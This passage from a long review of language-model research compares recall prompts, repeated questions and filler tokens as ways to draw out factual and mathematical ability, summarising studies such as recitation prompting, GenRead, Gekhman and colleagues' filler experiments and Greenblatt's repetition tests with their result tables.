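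A repeated question is weaker than a repeated claim because it doesn't propose an answer. The proof doesn't cover repeated questions directly, but the argument about shares applies to any block of text that recurs unchanged, and it is consistent with the small differences between three and five copies in the closed-book tests. Rereading probably stops helping after two or three copies, except on tasks like the long lists, while a model that writes down facts can add something new with each further token, whether or not it is true.

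## Experiments that ask the model to recall before answering

Studies of repeated questions rarely include a recall prompt, and none of the main studies of recall prompts has an arm that only repeats the question. The recall studies instead compare recall with a direct answer, a vote or some other text. Their token budgets range from one extra passage to twenty.

Sun and colleagues tested the first clear recall prompt. The model first writes a passage like those in its training data, and then only has to find the answer in that passage.

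They tested this on four models of the time: Google's PaLM and UL2, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's Codex. The questions came from three datasets: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (quiz questions) and HotpotQA (questions that need facts from two articles). In the recall arm, the model wrote 20 different passages for each question and answered once from each, and the most common answer was used as its final answer. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

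| Test | Model | One direct answer | Vote of 20 chains of thought | Vote of 20 recitations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | PaLM | 25.8 | not tested | 28.7 |
| Natural Questions | Codex | 31.5 | not tested | 35.8 |
| Natural Questions | UL2 | 10.2 | not tested | 14.2 |
| Natural Questions | OPT | 15.0 | not tested | 17.8 |
| TriviaQA | UL2 | 48.7 | not tested | 53.4 |
| TriviaQA | OPT | 45.9 | not tested | 49.0 |
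| HotpotQA | PaLM | 20.5 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| HotpotQA | UL2 | 17.0 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| HotpotQA | OPT | 16.7 | 16.9 | 17.8 |

Recitation did better in every comparison, but it used far more tokens than answering directly. The sample passages run from about 25 to 80 words, so the model probably wrote around 1,000 tokens per question when it recited first and only a few when it answered directly.

The comparison with chains of thought on HotpotQA is fairer, because both methods had 20 attempts and a vote, though the recitations were somewhat longer. Recitation's lead shrinks to between 0.9 and 2.7 points. If we assume that exactly one of the two methods was right on 15% of the 1,024 questions, a lead has to reach about 2.4 points to be statistically significant, and only the lead with PaLM does.

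One HotpotQA question shows how recitation might help. It asks which part of New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based in. In three chains of thought, the model named the director, Adriana Trigiani, and answered "New York City" twice and "Manhattan" once. Two of three recitations included a biographical line placing her in Greenwich Village, the correct answer.

### What a single recitation achieves

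The models' accuracy with one recitation instead of 20 can be calculated from an error analysis on TriviaQA. UL2 answered correctly in 45.7% of attempts (33.6% after reciting a passage that contained the answer and 12.1% after one that did not), three points below its score for answering directly. OPT scored 42.6% with one recitation and 45.9% without. A single recitation therefore made both models slightly less accurate, and the gain in the main results came from combining 20.

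Part of the loss may come from sampling. To get 20 different passages, Sun and colleagues had to add randomness to the wording, which also allows more errors. Of four passages UL2 recited about the start of daylight saving time in the United States, one described Britain, two gave no starting date, and only the fourth gave 1918.

The models could use a good passage. UL2 scored 41.0% on Natural Questions when the researchers supplied a passage known to contain the answer, compared with 14.2% when it used its own recitations. For 21% of the TriviaQA questions, none of UL2's 20 passages contained the right answer. For another 20%, at least one of its 20 final answers was right but lost the vote.

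Sun and colleagues didn't test whether 20 direct answers and a vote would have done as well as 20 recitations.

### One passage against ten votes

*MAPLE* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fills much of this gap with a retest that put 1,303 short factual questions to six open models. The researchers had found a sentence stating each fact, word for word, in the training data of OLMo2, one of the model families tested. The OLMo2 models therefore had the chance to learn these facts, though this doesn't prove that they did.

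The experiments tested two recall prompts: the recitation prompt, which includes example passages, and GenRead, which asks for a passage without examples. Each model wrote one passage, always choosing the most probable next token, and then answered. A separate condition used the most common of ten direct answers.

| Model | One direct answer | Vote of ten direct answers | One recitation | One GenRead passage |
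| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2 7B | 46.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.1 | 43.2 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.6 | 50.9 | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| OLMo2 32B | 63.2 | 62.2 | 69.4 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.1 | 56.1 | 61.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 73.8 |

Both prompts raised accuracy by about six points on average, while voting barely changed it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to giving each method a fair token budget on factual questions. Joo and colleagues did not match the arms by tokens, but if a passage takes 100 tokens and an answer takes ten, the model writes about the same amount in both. The result also suggests that the unfair comparison in the 2022 study is a less serious problem, since voting alone would probably have added little to the direct answers there.

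It is less clear why one recitation helped these models and hurt UL2 and OPT. The newer models know more and follow instructions better, and the most probable passage is likely to contain fewer errors than a randomly sampled one. The scoring was also more lenient, since any answer containing the right name counted as correct, which favours prompts that lead to longer answers.

The average combines corrections with new errors. Recitation corrected 20% to 27% of the answers a model had got wrong, but turned 6% to 9% of its correct answers into wrong ones. GenRead corrected 20% to 33% and introduced errors in 7% to 12%. To measure what a model can do, an evaluator might run both the direct prompt and the recall prompt and count a success on either, but this gives the model two attempts, so the baseline should have two as well.

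Joo and colleagues also checked whether the model would have reached the corrected answers anyway if asked often enough. Llama 3 70B never answered about 320 of the questions correctly in 20 direct samples at a high temperature. A fresh set of direct samples recovered none of these, while recitation recovered 15% and GenRead 25%, in a single attempt each. Across all six models, the two prompts recovered between 7% and 25% of such questions, and fresh direct samples recovered at most 0.4%. This is good evidence of latent capability, though the model may have inferred some of the recovered answers from the passage instead of recalling stored facts.

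When GenRead failed to correct an answer, it usually lowered the rank of the right answer's first token in the model's predictions. A bad passage seems to reinforce the model's mistake, which fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that selecting traces without false facts improves accuracy.

The nearest evidence on how rereading would have done on these questions is Shaier and colleagues' closed-book test, in which five copies of the question raised accuracy by less than one point on average. That test used different models and questions, so the comparison with the six-point gain is only a rough guide. Still, a smaller gain from rereading is what one would expect if the model needs a fact that the prompt doesn't contain.

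### A cue for models that already reason

Asking a model to recall a passage before answering made sense when models answered immediately. Many models now write a reasoning trace by default, so the question is now whether a prompt can make them recall more than they already try to.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, asked four reasoning models to answer TriviaQA and Natural Questions without any documents, with and without the cue "think step-by-step". They also tested the three open models with reasoning turned off by forcing it to be empty. For comparison, they did the same with MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Each cell gives the scores with reasoning off, with reasoning on, and with both reasoning and the cue.

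| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.2 / 60.1 / 61.2 | 24.6 / 30.7 / 32.0 | 25.9 / 80.9 / 80.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 / 55.1 / 56.1 | 23.1 / 28.0 / 28.7 | 71.6 / 85.8 / 84.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 / 12.7 / 12.8 | 6.8 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 65.5 / 64.9 / 64.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested / 90.8 / 91.5 | not tested / 57.0 / 58.1 | not tested / 90.4 / 91.6 |

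Reasoning added 15 points to GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA, and the cue added one more. Longer answers are unlikely to explain these gains, because a second model reduced each response to a single answer before scoring, so listing several guesses didn't help.

The smallest model barely improved on either factual test. It may have few facts to recall, like the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that had never stored most of the facts Calderon and colleagues asked about. Or it may have been recalling facts in its answers even with reasoning supposedly off. It solved 65.5% of the MATH problems in that condition, which is hard to believe unless it wrote its working in the answer.

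The cue raised all eight scores on the factual tests, by an average of 0.8 points, and four of the gains were statistically significant or close to one point. On MATH, it lowered the scores of the three open models, though only Olmo's drop was significant.

Ma and Hewitt attribute the contrast to training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards traces that lead to correct solutions, so the models already write useful steps on those problems without being told to. They have had less of this training on recall. Someone trying to remember Australia's capital might go through its big cities, then think of purpose-built capitals, and arrive at Canberra. A model trained on algebra may not do this by default.

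GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation. The cue raised its MATH score by 1.2 points, a significant gain and slightly larger than its gain on either factual test. Perhaps the cue makes this model reason a little more about everything. The explanation could still be right for the open models, but the evidence for it is three small declines, two of which might be due to chance.

Token use is known for one model. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B wrote an average of 94 tokens before answering a TriviaQA question, 41 when it was right and 174 when it was wrong. After Ma and Hewitt trained it further on trivia questions, the cue added about 12 tokens to the average trace. An average of 94 tokens is enough for four more copies of a 20-token question. Ma and Hewitt tested neither extra copies nor filler of the same length, so the 15 points combine the effects of the recalled content, the extra computation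 and the switch from one mode to another. "Think step-by-step" also doesn't ask for facts, so it is a recall prompt only to the extent that the model responds by recalling some.

### Common sense, with other texts as controls

A year before the recitation study, *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3 to write short statements to help with everyday questions. For "penguins have ___ wings", a useful statement is that birds have two wings and penguins are birds. GPT-3 wrote up to 20 statements per question, each at most 64 tokens long on most tests. Another model, usually Google's T5, then processed the question with each statement in turn and output the answer to which it had assigned the highest probability.

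This is recall by one model on behalf of another, so most of the results show that GPT-3 knew things that T5 didn't. The study's controls are still useful, because Liu and colleagues replaced the statements with other texts from GPT-3. On NumerSense, a test of numerical common sense like the penguin question, T5 scored:

- 67.5% with no added text
- 68.5% with random sentences
- 70.5% with continuations of the question
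- 73.0% with GPT-3's direct answers
- 78.0% with the statements.

Random sentences used a similar number of tokens and produced almost no gain, so the content of the statements must account for most of the gain. More surprisingly, the statements beat GPT-3's own answers, which contain the information T5 needs in the most direct form. On another test, CommonsenseQA, the direct answers did better, scoring 51.8% against 47.3% for the statements.

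GPT-3 also gained nine points on NumerSense from statements it had generated itself, which is a case of self-recall. T5's gain depended on the size of the model that generated the statements. Those from a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 raised T5's score by five points, but those from the two smallest versions didn't help significantly.

### Recalling methods

A model can also recall how to solve a type of problem. In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models write three to five related problems with solutions before answering the original question. Given a question about the chance that both pilots on a plane get the fish dinner, GPT-3.5 wrote and solved three problems about drawing balls and marbles without replacement, then solved the original correctly.

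This *analogical prompting* raised GPT-3.5's score on MATH from 33.9% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 37.3%, and on school mathematics (GSM8K) from 75.8% to 77.8%. Yasunaga and colleagues acknowledge that their method generates more tokens than the prompts without examples, but they didn't give those prompts extra tokens to match. Their prompt also told the model to copy out the original problem before solving it, and nobody can tell from these results how much of the gain came from this second copy of the question.

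Their programming test is the best sign that recall reveals a skill. GPT-4 solved 37% of the problems in at least one of ten attempts when it first wrote a short tutorial and some related problems, compared with 29% when it only reasoned step by step. But each attempt with recall was much longer, so the same number of tokens would have allowed many more step-by-step attempts.

If the recalled method is what helps, relevant examples should beat irrelevant ones. *Relevant or Random* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having GPT-3.5 write the same number of examples each time and varying only their kind. On GSM8K, it scored 71.5% after writing relevant problems and 76.3% after writing questions and answers unrelated to mathematics, such as how to bake chocolate chip cookies. Irrelevant examples also did better on MATH. Relevant ones did best on average across five reasoning tasks,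 such as ordering objects from clues, but by only 1.3 points.

The relevant problems were harder, and GPT-3.5 often solved them incorrectly. In a check of 50 examples of each kind from MATH, solutions were correct for 62% of the relevant problems and 86% of the random mathematics problems. Qin and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than relevance. Their follow-up suggests that relevance also matters once the solutions are correct. When GPT-4 supplied the solutions, the score on MATH was 44.4% with relevant examples and 40.0% with random mathematics problems. So recalling a relevant method may well help, but a model that can't solve the original problem often can't write a correct example of a similar one.

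Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, repeated the experiment on newer models, including GPT-4.1. In one arm, the model wrote a related problem with its answer and then solved the test problem. In an arm they added, the model only read an example it had written earlier. The model had to answer without showing its working in every arm, which explains the low scores. Averaged over five models and two mathematics tests, writing an example raised accuracy by 5.0 points over a direct answer, and reading one raised it by 1.2.

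This result seems to favor recall over reading, and Gwak and colleagues attribute it to the act of creating the problem. That explanation is hard to reconcile with how these models work, since identical text should have the same effect whoever wrote it, but the text here wasn't identical. A model that writes a related problem has already read the real one, whereas worked examples usually come first in a prompt, so the model processes them before it reads the problem they are meant to help solve.

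One of their additional tests supports this interpretation. When GPT-4o received the example and copied it out before solving the problem, its score on MATH rose from 32.6% to 35.9%, compared with 37.9% when it wrote its own example. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, copying recovered a similar share of the gap, about two thirds. Copying adds no new knowledge and is closer to rereading, except that the repeated text is an example and repeating it uses output tokens. With fifty random characters in place of the example, Llama 3.3 70B gained about one point on GSM8K, less than half its gain with a real example.

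The advantage mostly disappeared when the models could show their working. In that case, writing an example first added 1.2 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH. On present evidence, recall prompts reveal a model's knowledge of facts much more clearly than its skills. A model that works through a problem step by step is already using whatever method it knows, so recalling an example adds little. But working step by step won't supply the name of a book's author if nothing in the text prompts the model to recall it.

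## Experiments that replace recalled facts or repeated questions with filler

A model that writes down facts before answering gains both the facts and more tokens to compute over. Most recall experiments can't separate the effects of the two, because they compare a long recalled text with a short direct answer. Experiments can separate them by replacing the recalled text with filler of roughly the same length.

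Gekhman and colleagues substituted filler for the facts a model had recalled. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares filler with extra copies of the question. These experiments come closest to testing recall against rereading at equal length, because both compare one of these prompts with filler.

### Filler used to do nothing

Pfau and colleagues (2024) cite two 2023 studies, by Lanham and colleagues and by Sachan, in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. Their own experiments showed that the architecture doesn't prevent a model from benefiting from filler. They trained a model with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list sum to zero. It reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer, and failed without them even after five times as many training steps. But it learned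 to use the dots only when its training included worked solutions whose parts could be done in parallel; solutions in which each step depended on the last weren't enough.

Larger models have since gained the ability without such training. In Greenblatt's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, did clearly better with filler, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not.

### Recalled facts against filler

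Gekhman and colleagues used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asked for manufacturers, record labels, authors and spouses. Turning reasoning on helped all three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, and helped the weakest most. The models weren't using reasoning to break hard questions into easier ones, since about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step. The rest showed no sign of benefiting more, though there were too few for a precise comparison.

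To find out what the traces were doing, the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash under several conditions:

| Condition | Text added before the answer | Reasoning mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | none | off |
| Ordinary reasoning | the model's own trace | on |
| Short filler | "Let me think." once | on |
| Long filler | "Let me think." repeated to the length of the trace | on |
| Facts in place of the trace | facts extracted from the trace | on |
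| Facts in the prompt | the same facts, as extra context | off |
| Filler in place of the facts | an empty phrase repeated to the length of the facts | on or off |

In every condition except ordinary reasoning, the researchers inserted the added text and the model generated only its answer. The filler therefore gave the model room for more parallel computation but no extra sequential steps, just as repeating the question does.

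The table below gives the percentage of single answers that were correct. The last two rows come from a simulation in which the researchers kept only some of the model's 100 traces per question.

| Condition | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Long filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Only traces that recall facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
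| Only traces whose facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

Long filler made of a meaningless phrase produced most of the improvement that ordinary reasoning did. On SimpleQA-Verified, filler added 5.6 points and reasoning added 7.3. On EntityQuestions, filler added 9.7 points and reasoning added 11.2.

These fractions are approximate because the rows cover slightly different questions. The figures for ordinary reasoning leave out 25 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions, for which the model never produced one of the kinds of trace the simulation needed. Depending on how it did on those, its accuracy on all 1,000 questions was between 27.2% and 29.7% on SimpleQA-Verified and between 54.7% and 58.6% on EntityQuestions. Real traces therefore beat filler of the same length by 1.0 to 3.5 points on SimpleQA-Verified, but on EntityQuestions the difference could be anywhere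 from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.2.

Long filler also switches the model into reasoning mode, so if that mode helps at all, some of the 5.6- and 9.7-point gains must come from it rather than from the added computation. Gekhman and colleagues controlled for the mode with a short filler, a single "Let me think." Long filler consistently did better, so length matters too.

One question illustrates the effect of length. Asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with it on. The reasoning trace contained no useful recalled facts, only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that the model could not run. The model also answered 2018 when given long filler, but gave a wrong year with short filler. Because the trace mostly repeated the question, this is a small,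 accidental case of rereading, and long filler worked as well.

### Why the facts still matter

Gekhman and colleagues still conclude that recalled facts produce most of the gain from reasoning. They base this on pass@k with up to 100 attempts, whereas the table above counts single answers. Over many attempts, filler never matched real traces. A short list of facts recovered most of the gain even with reasoning off, and did much better than filler of the same length. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with facts worked as well as ordinary reasoning.

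The two measures can disagree because real traces vary, whereas filler puts nearly the same text before every attempt, so an answer that is very unlikely on one attempt stays unlikely on all of them. Suppose one real trace in fifty mentions a fact that leads to the answer. The model's chance of success is only 2% on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 87%. An evaluator would therefore see little benefit from the recalled facts when measuring how the model usually answers, but a large benefit when measuring what it could be brought to say.

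More filler doesn't close the gap. The researchers varied its length and summarised the results with a score,

Ω = Σ k·rₖ / Σ k,

where k runs from 1 to 100 and rₖ is the percentage by which a condition raises pass@k over a direct answer. Three quarters of the weight falls on values of k above 50, so Ω mainly reflects what a model can reach in many attempts. On SimpleQA-Verified, it rose until the filler was 2,048 tokens long, with small fluctuations, and then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. A bigger token budget spent on filler eventually makes the model worse.

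The facts helped partly by naming candidate answers. In the main experiment, the researchers removed only statements that presented a name as the answer. A list of Nepal's royal family could still include Birendra, as long as it didn't call him the tenth king. When they removed every fact that mentioned the correct answer, the benefit shrank, but the remaining facts still did considerably better than filler. So the model seems to benefit both from seeing the right name, as in a multiple-choice test, and from related facts that don't contain it.

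The filler's meaning complicates the comparison. With reasoning off, the researchers repeated "There is no factual information in the context," which might lower a model's confidence. That effect can't explain the whole advantage of the facts, because they also helped more than filler with reasoning on, when the filler was "Let me think."

One reason these results don't settle whether recall or rereading reveals more is that the length of the supplied facts leaves out the work of producing them. The facts take up far fewer tokens than a whole trace, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write the trace first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, then extracted the facts and filtered out the answers, which required knowing the correct one. A model given a recall prompt has to use tokens to write out what it recalls, so the fairest figure from this study for single answers is the lead of whole traces over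 filler of the same length, which is at most 3.5 points.

The other gap is that no condition repeated the question. The filler condition shows how extra length affects answers to a factual question, but repeating the question might have a larger, smaller or equal effect.

### When the recalled facts are false

Unlike a repeated question, a recalled fact can introduce an error. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check each fact in every trace separately. They checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them. They then discarded traces that contained no facts, or that contained facts the search could neither confirm nor refute, and compared the rest.

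On SimpleQA-Verified, the model answered correctly after 41.4% of traces in which every fact was true and after 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could produce this pattern even if the false facts did no harm. A model that knows little about an obscure painter will get both the painter's biography and the final answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question. They used questions with at least ten traces of each kind and left out those the model always got right or always got wrong. They plotted each question's success rate after flawed traces against its rate after clean ones. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the line runs close to the origin, a model that answers a question correctly half the time after clean traces would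 do so about 42% of the time after flawed ones, a much smaller drop than the one from 71.1% to 32.2%.

Even this may overstate the effect, because chance alone flattens such a line. If the true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, each question had only ten clean traces, and false facts did no harm, the expected slope would be 0.83. With 50 clean traces per question, it would be 0.96. Ten was the minimum, and many questions must have had more, so chance probably explains only part of the result. False facts may also sometimes be a result of an error rather than its cause. Once the model has picked the wrong person, it will go on to list that person's achievements as if they belonged to someone else. Changing a single fact in a trace and letting the model answer again would be a better test of harm.

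The simulation in the earlier table gives a rough estimate of how much avoiding errors could improve accuracy. Keeping only traces that recalled facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and also requiring the facts to be true raised it to 31.3%. Doing this on a real question would mean generating several traces and looking up every fact in them, which takes many more tokens than a single recall prompt and requires information from outside the model.

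### Repeated problems against filler

Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested models on two sets of mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately. One set contained arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − …). The other contained 907 fairly easy competition problems, most of them from a contest for American middle schools. Before each problem, the model saw ten examples of the format.

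The rereading prompt repeated the problem, labelling each new copy "repeat 2", "repeat 3" and so on. The filler prompt contained the numbers from 1 up to some limit after the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic, one copy | Ten copies | Counting to 100 | Competition, one copy | Five copies | Counting to 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
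| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 | 39.4 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 | 46.1 to 47.1 | 53.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 31.6 | 35.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 18.4 |

Counting helped Opus 4.5 almost exactly as much as rereading did, so the words in the extra copies seem to have added at most one percentage point. The model needed extra tokens in which to keep working on the problem, and numbers served as well as a restatement. Rows of dots and 300 words of placeholder Latin did too, with scores of 50% and 51% on the competition problems.

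GPT-5.2, by contrast, gained 8.3 points on arithmetic from repetition and 1.2 from counting, a gain within the range of chance. The gap was smaller on competition problems, where it gained 4.0 and 2.1 points. Greenblatt interprets this to mean that models become able to use repeated problems rather suddenly at some level of ability, whereas their use of filler improves gradually until it helps about as much as repetition. This would also explain why Leviathan and colleagues, testing somewhat older models, saw no benefit from padding with full stops.

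The strangest result is Gemini 3 Pro's drop on arithmetic, from 53.2% to 31.8%, when it had to count to 100. This may not be a real loss of ability. Users can't turn off this model's reasoning, so Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. In a follow-up, Greenblatt notes that Gemini models produce reasoning much more often with some amounts of filler or repetition. If counting to 100 had that effect on the arithmetic problems, many responses would have been marked wrong for containing reasoning rather than for an incorrect answer. On the competition problems, the same model gained about seven points from either filler or repetition.

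A reader of the post asked whether the gain came from the wording of the prompt, which described the filler as "extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt tried several versions on Opus 4.5 and found that the filler tokens themselves made the difference. Accuracy with filler was 51.1% when the prompt included this explanation and 50.4% when it didn't. When the prompt mentioned filler but contained none, accuracy was 45.8%, barely above the 45.2% for a direct answer.

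### How well the lengths match

Greenblatt chose the number of copies and the length of the count because they had worked best in earlier runs, and did not match their token counts. An arithmetic expression is perhaps 30 tokens long, so nine more copies with their labels would add more than 300 tokens. Counting to 100 adds between 100 and 200, depending on how a model splits numbers and spaces into tokens. On the competition problems, counting probably adds more tokens than repetition does, since four more copies might add 250 and counting to 300 adds at least 300.

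Greenblatt also tested a range of lengths on some Claude models, which allows a closer match in token count. One extra copy of an arithmetic problem and a count to 30 probably each add 30 to 60 tokens. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points from the extra copy and 9.7 from counting. On the competition problems, it gained 4.0 points from one extra copy and 3.8 from the same count. For Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the two gains on arithmetic were within about two points of each other, in either direction. At matched lengths, these Claude models get about the same benefit from rereading a mathematics problem as from counting.

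Most of the benefit also comes from small amounts of repetition or filler. Opus 4.5 scored 55.1% on arithmetic with two copies of the question, 58.5% with three, 59.9% with five and 59.9% with forty. With counting as filler, its score peaked at a count to 100 and was three points lower at a count to 1,000. In a comparison of prompts at several hundred tokens, the gains from both rereading and filler will probably have levelled off.

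These problems are too short to show the full benefit of rereading, though. In the task with the list of fifty names, counting couldn't replace the second copy.

### Newer models and other kinds of filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) repeated the filler half of the experiment on 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, with 1,000 problems per task and filler lengths measured in each model's own tokens. Their results for Opus 4.5 are close to Greenblatt's. Counting raised its score from 45.8% to 57.0% on similar arithmetic problems, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplying four-digit numbers. GPT-5.2 again gained little, rising three points on arithmetic and falling two on multiplication.

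Among the newer models, GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems without filler, so this test cannot measure a benefit for it. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler, the largest gain in the study, but that figure is unreliable. Baherwani and colleagues could not write the start of this model's replies, and they warn that the results may depend on which responses they could use. Their error margins suggest that they counted about 400 of its direct answers but only about 80 of its answers after filler.

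They also found that the choice of filler matters. Random numbers and the digits of π lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication when the prompt contained no examples, but raised it when there were ten. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to almost zero, because the model began to ramble instead of giving short answers. *Score × Decoder* (2026) reports that a countdown helped a base model (one without chat training) while dots barely did, and attributes the difference to the countdown's meaning. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), spaces, full stops and line breaks raised some open models' scores on multiple-choice exams by up to 12 points, depending on the character and the number used.

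No filler is neutral. If a researcher picks one that hurts the model's performance, recalled facts or repeated questions will look more helpful than they are. The sensible precaution is to try several kinds of filler and compare each prompt with the one that performs best.

Extra computation may not fully explain the gains, either. In one experiment on Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question, so the model couldn't use those tokens to work on the problem. It still did better at multiplication than without filler. The researchers suggest that the filler changed how the model spread its attention, or where the answer appeared in the text. They didn't test filler made of repeated questions.

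### Recall without writing anything down

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that a model given filler can still be recalling facts. They asked questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and added dots, numbers or letters before the answer. On questions that add a number to one recalled fact, such as the age at which Mozart died, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. With two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3 rose only from 21% to 24%, while Kimi K2 rose from 27% to 36%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as causal attention would predict.

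The researchers then examined the internal states over the dots using the *logit lens*, which converts a state from the middle of the computation into the token the model would output if it stopped there. In the tungsten question, the first number tended to appear over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got a question wrong, usually both numbers appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

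The model's states over the dots carried information that affected its answer. Brauer and colleagues tested this with pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the states over the dots from the first question into the second. When the model then answered the second question, the first question's answer rose from about the 96th most likely to the 11th, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases.

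A model can thus recall facts silently while it processes meaningless tokens, and a repeated question presumably gives it room to do the same. This helps explain how "Let me think." could produce so much of the gain on factual questions. It also means that the gap between recalled facts and filler measures how much writing facts down adds to any silent recall. The model can process a written fact again from the lowest layer, which it can't do with a number that appears only in a late layer at a filler dot.

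*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) comes closest to comparing rereading with filler on stored facts. Its questions chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. It raised Opus 4's accuracy from 17% to 31% on two-step questions. Greenblatt reports that repeating the question works similarly well.

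The models can recall the individual facts, however. When asked for each step separately, Opus 4.5 was right 99.7% of the time. The models struggle to use one recalled fact to look up the next without writing the first one down. A recall prompt would remove that difficulty by letting the model write "86" and then look up the element. With reasoning on, Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of the whole set right. For chained facts, writing the steps down reveals far more of what a model can do than filler or rereading does, although the token counts in that comparison aren't equal.

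Repetition helped much more when the facts were in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of facts, such as every winner of a prize by year, so that it could look up each step instead of remembering it. When the problem and tables were repeated, it correctly answered every two- and three-step question and more than three quarters of the four-step questions.

### Why the two comparisons don't combine

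Models do better with recalled facts than with filler on factual questions. On mathematics, some strong models do about equally well with repeated problems and with filler. If filler were a fixed standard of comparison, these results would imply that recalled facts work better than repeated questions.

But filler helps more on some tasks than others. DeepSeek V3 gained 18 points from it when adding a number to a recalled fact, but only 1.3 points in Greenblatt's arithmetic test, which was no more than chance. Nobody knows how a repeated question would compare with filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and the mathematics results offer little guidance there. The second copy might do better than "Let me think" by making an obscure name easier to identify, or it might do worse because it wouldn't switch the model into reasoning mode.

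The filler also differed. Gekhman and colleagues put a phrase where the model's reasoning would normally go and matched its length to that of different reasoning traces. Greenblatt put numbers in the user's message and chose the amount that worked best. Gekhman and colleagues drew their main conclusion from up to 100 attempts per question, while Greenblatt counted single answers. The benefit of facts over filler depends heavily on the number of attempts.

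Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model in both studies, and Gekhman and colleagues ran their filler and fact conditions only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They already have the questions, the traces and the length of each trace, so they could make the missing comparison by replacing "Let me think." with copies of the question and running the model again.

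## Training on tests, and where the comparison with human memory fails

In the testing-effect experiments, recalling a passage could help students only by changing what they remembered later. A recall prompt can't help a model in that way, because it doesn't change the model's weights. The model answers seconds after writing down the facts it recalled, while they are all still in its context.

Training changes a model's weights, so it is closer to studying than prompting is. A few researchers have trained models on tests, in one case with the psychologists' experiments explicitly in mind.

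### Adding quizzes to the training text

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) took the idea for *TELLME* from Roediger and Karpicke. They continued training four small models (one to eight billion parameters) on 100,000 Bloomberg news articles and 100,000 medical research abstracts. After each text they placed three questions with answers, written by GPT-4o-mini. The questions deliberately went beyond the text. For example, an article about a French banking bill that restricted high-frequency trading was followed by a question about how such trading affects market volatility.

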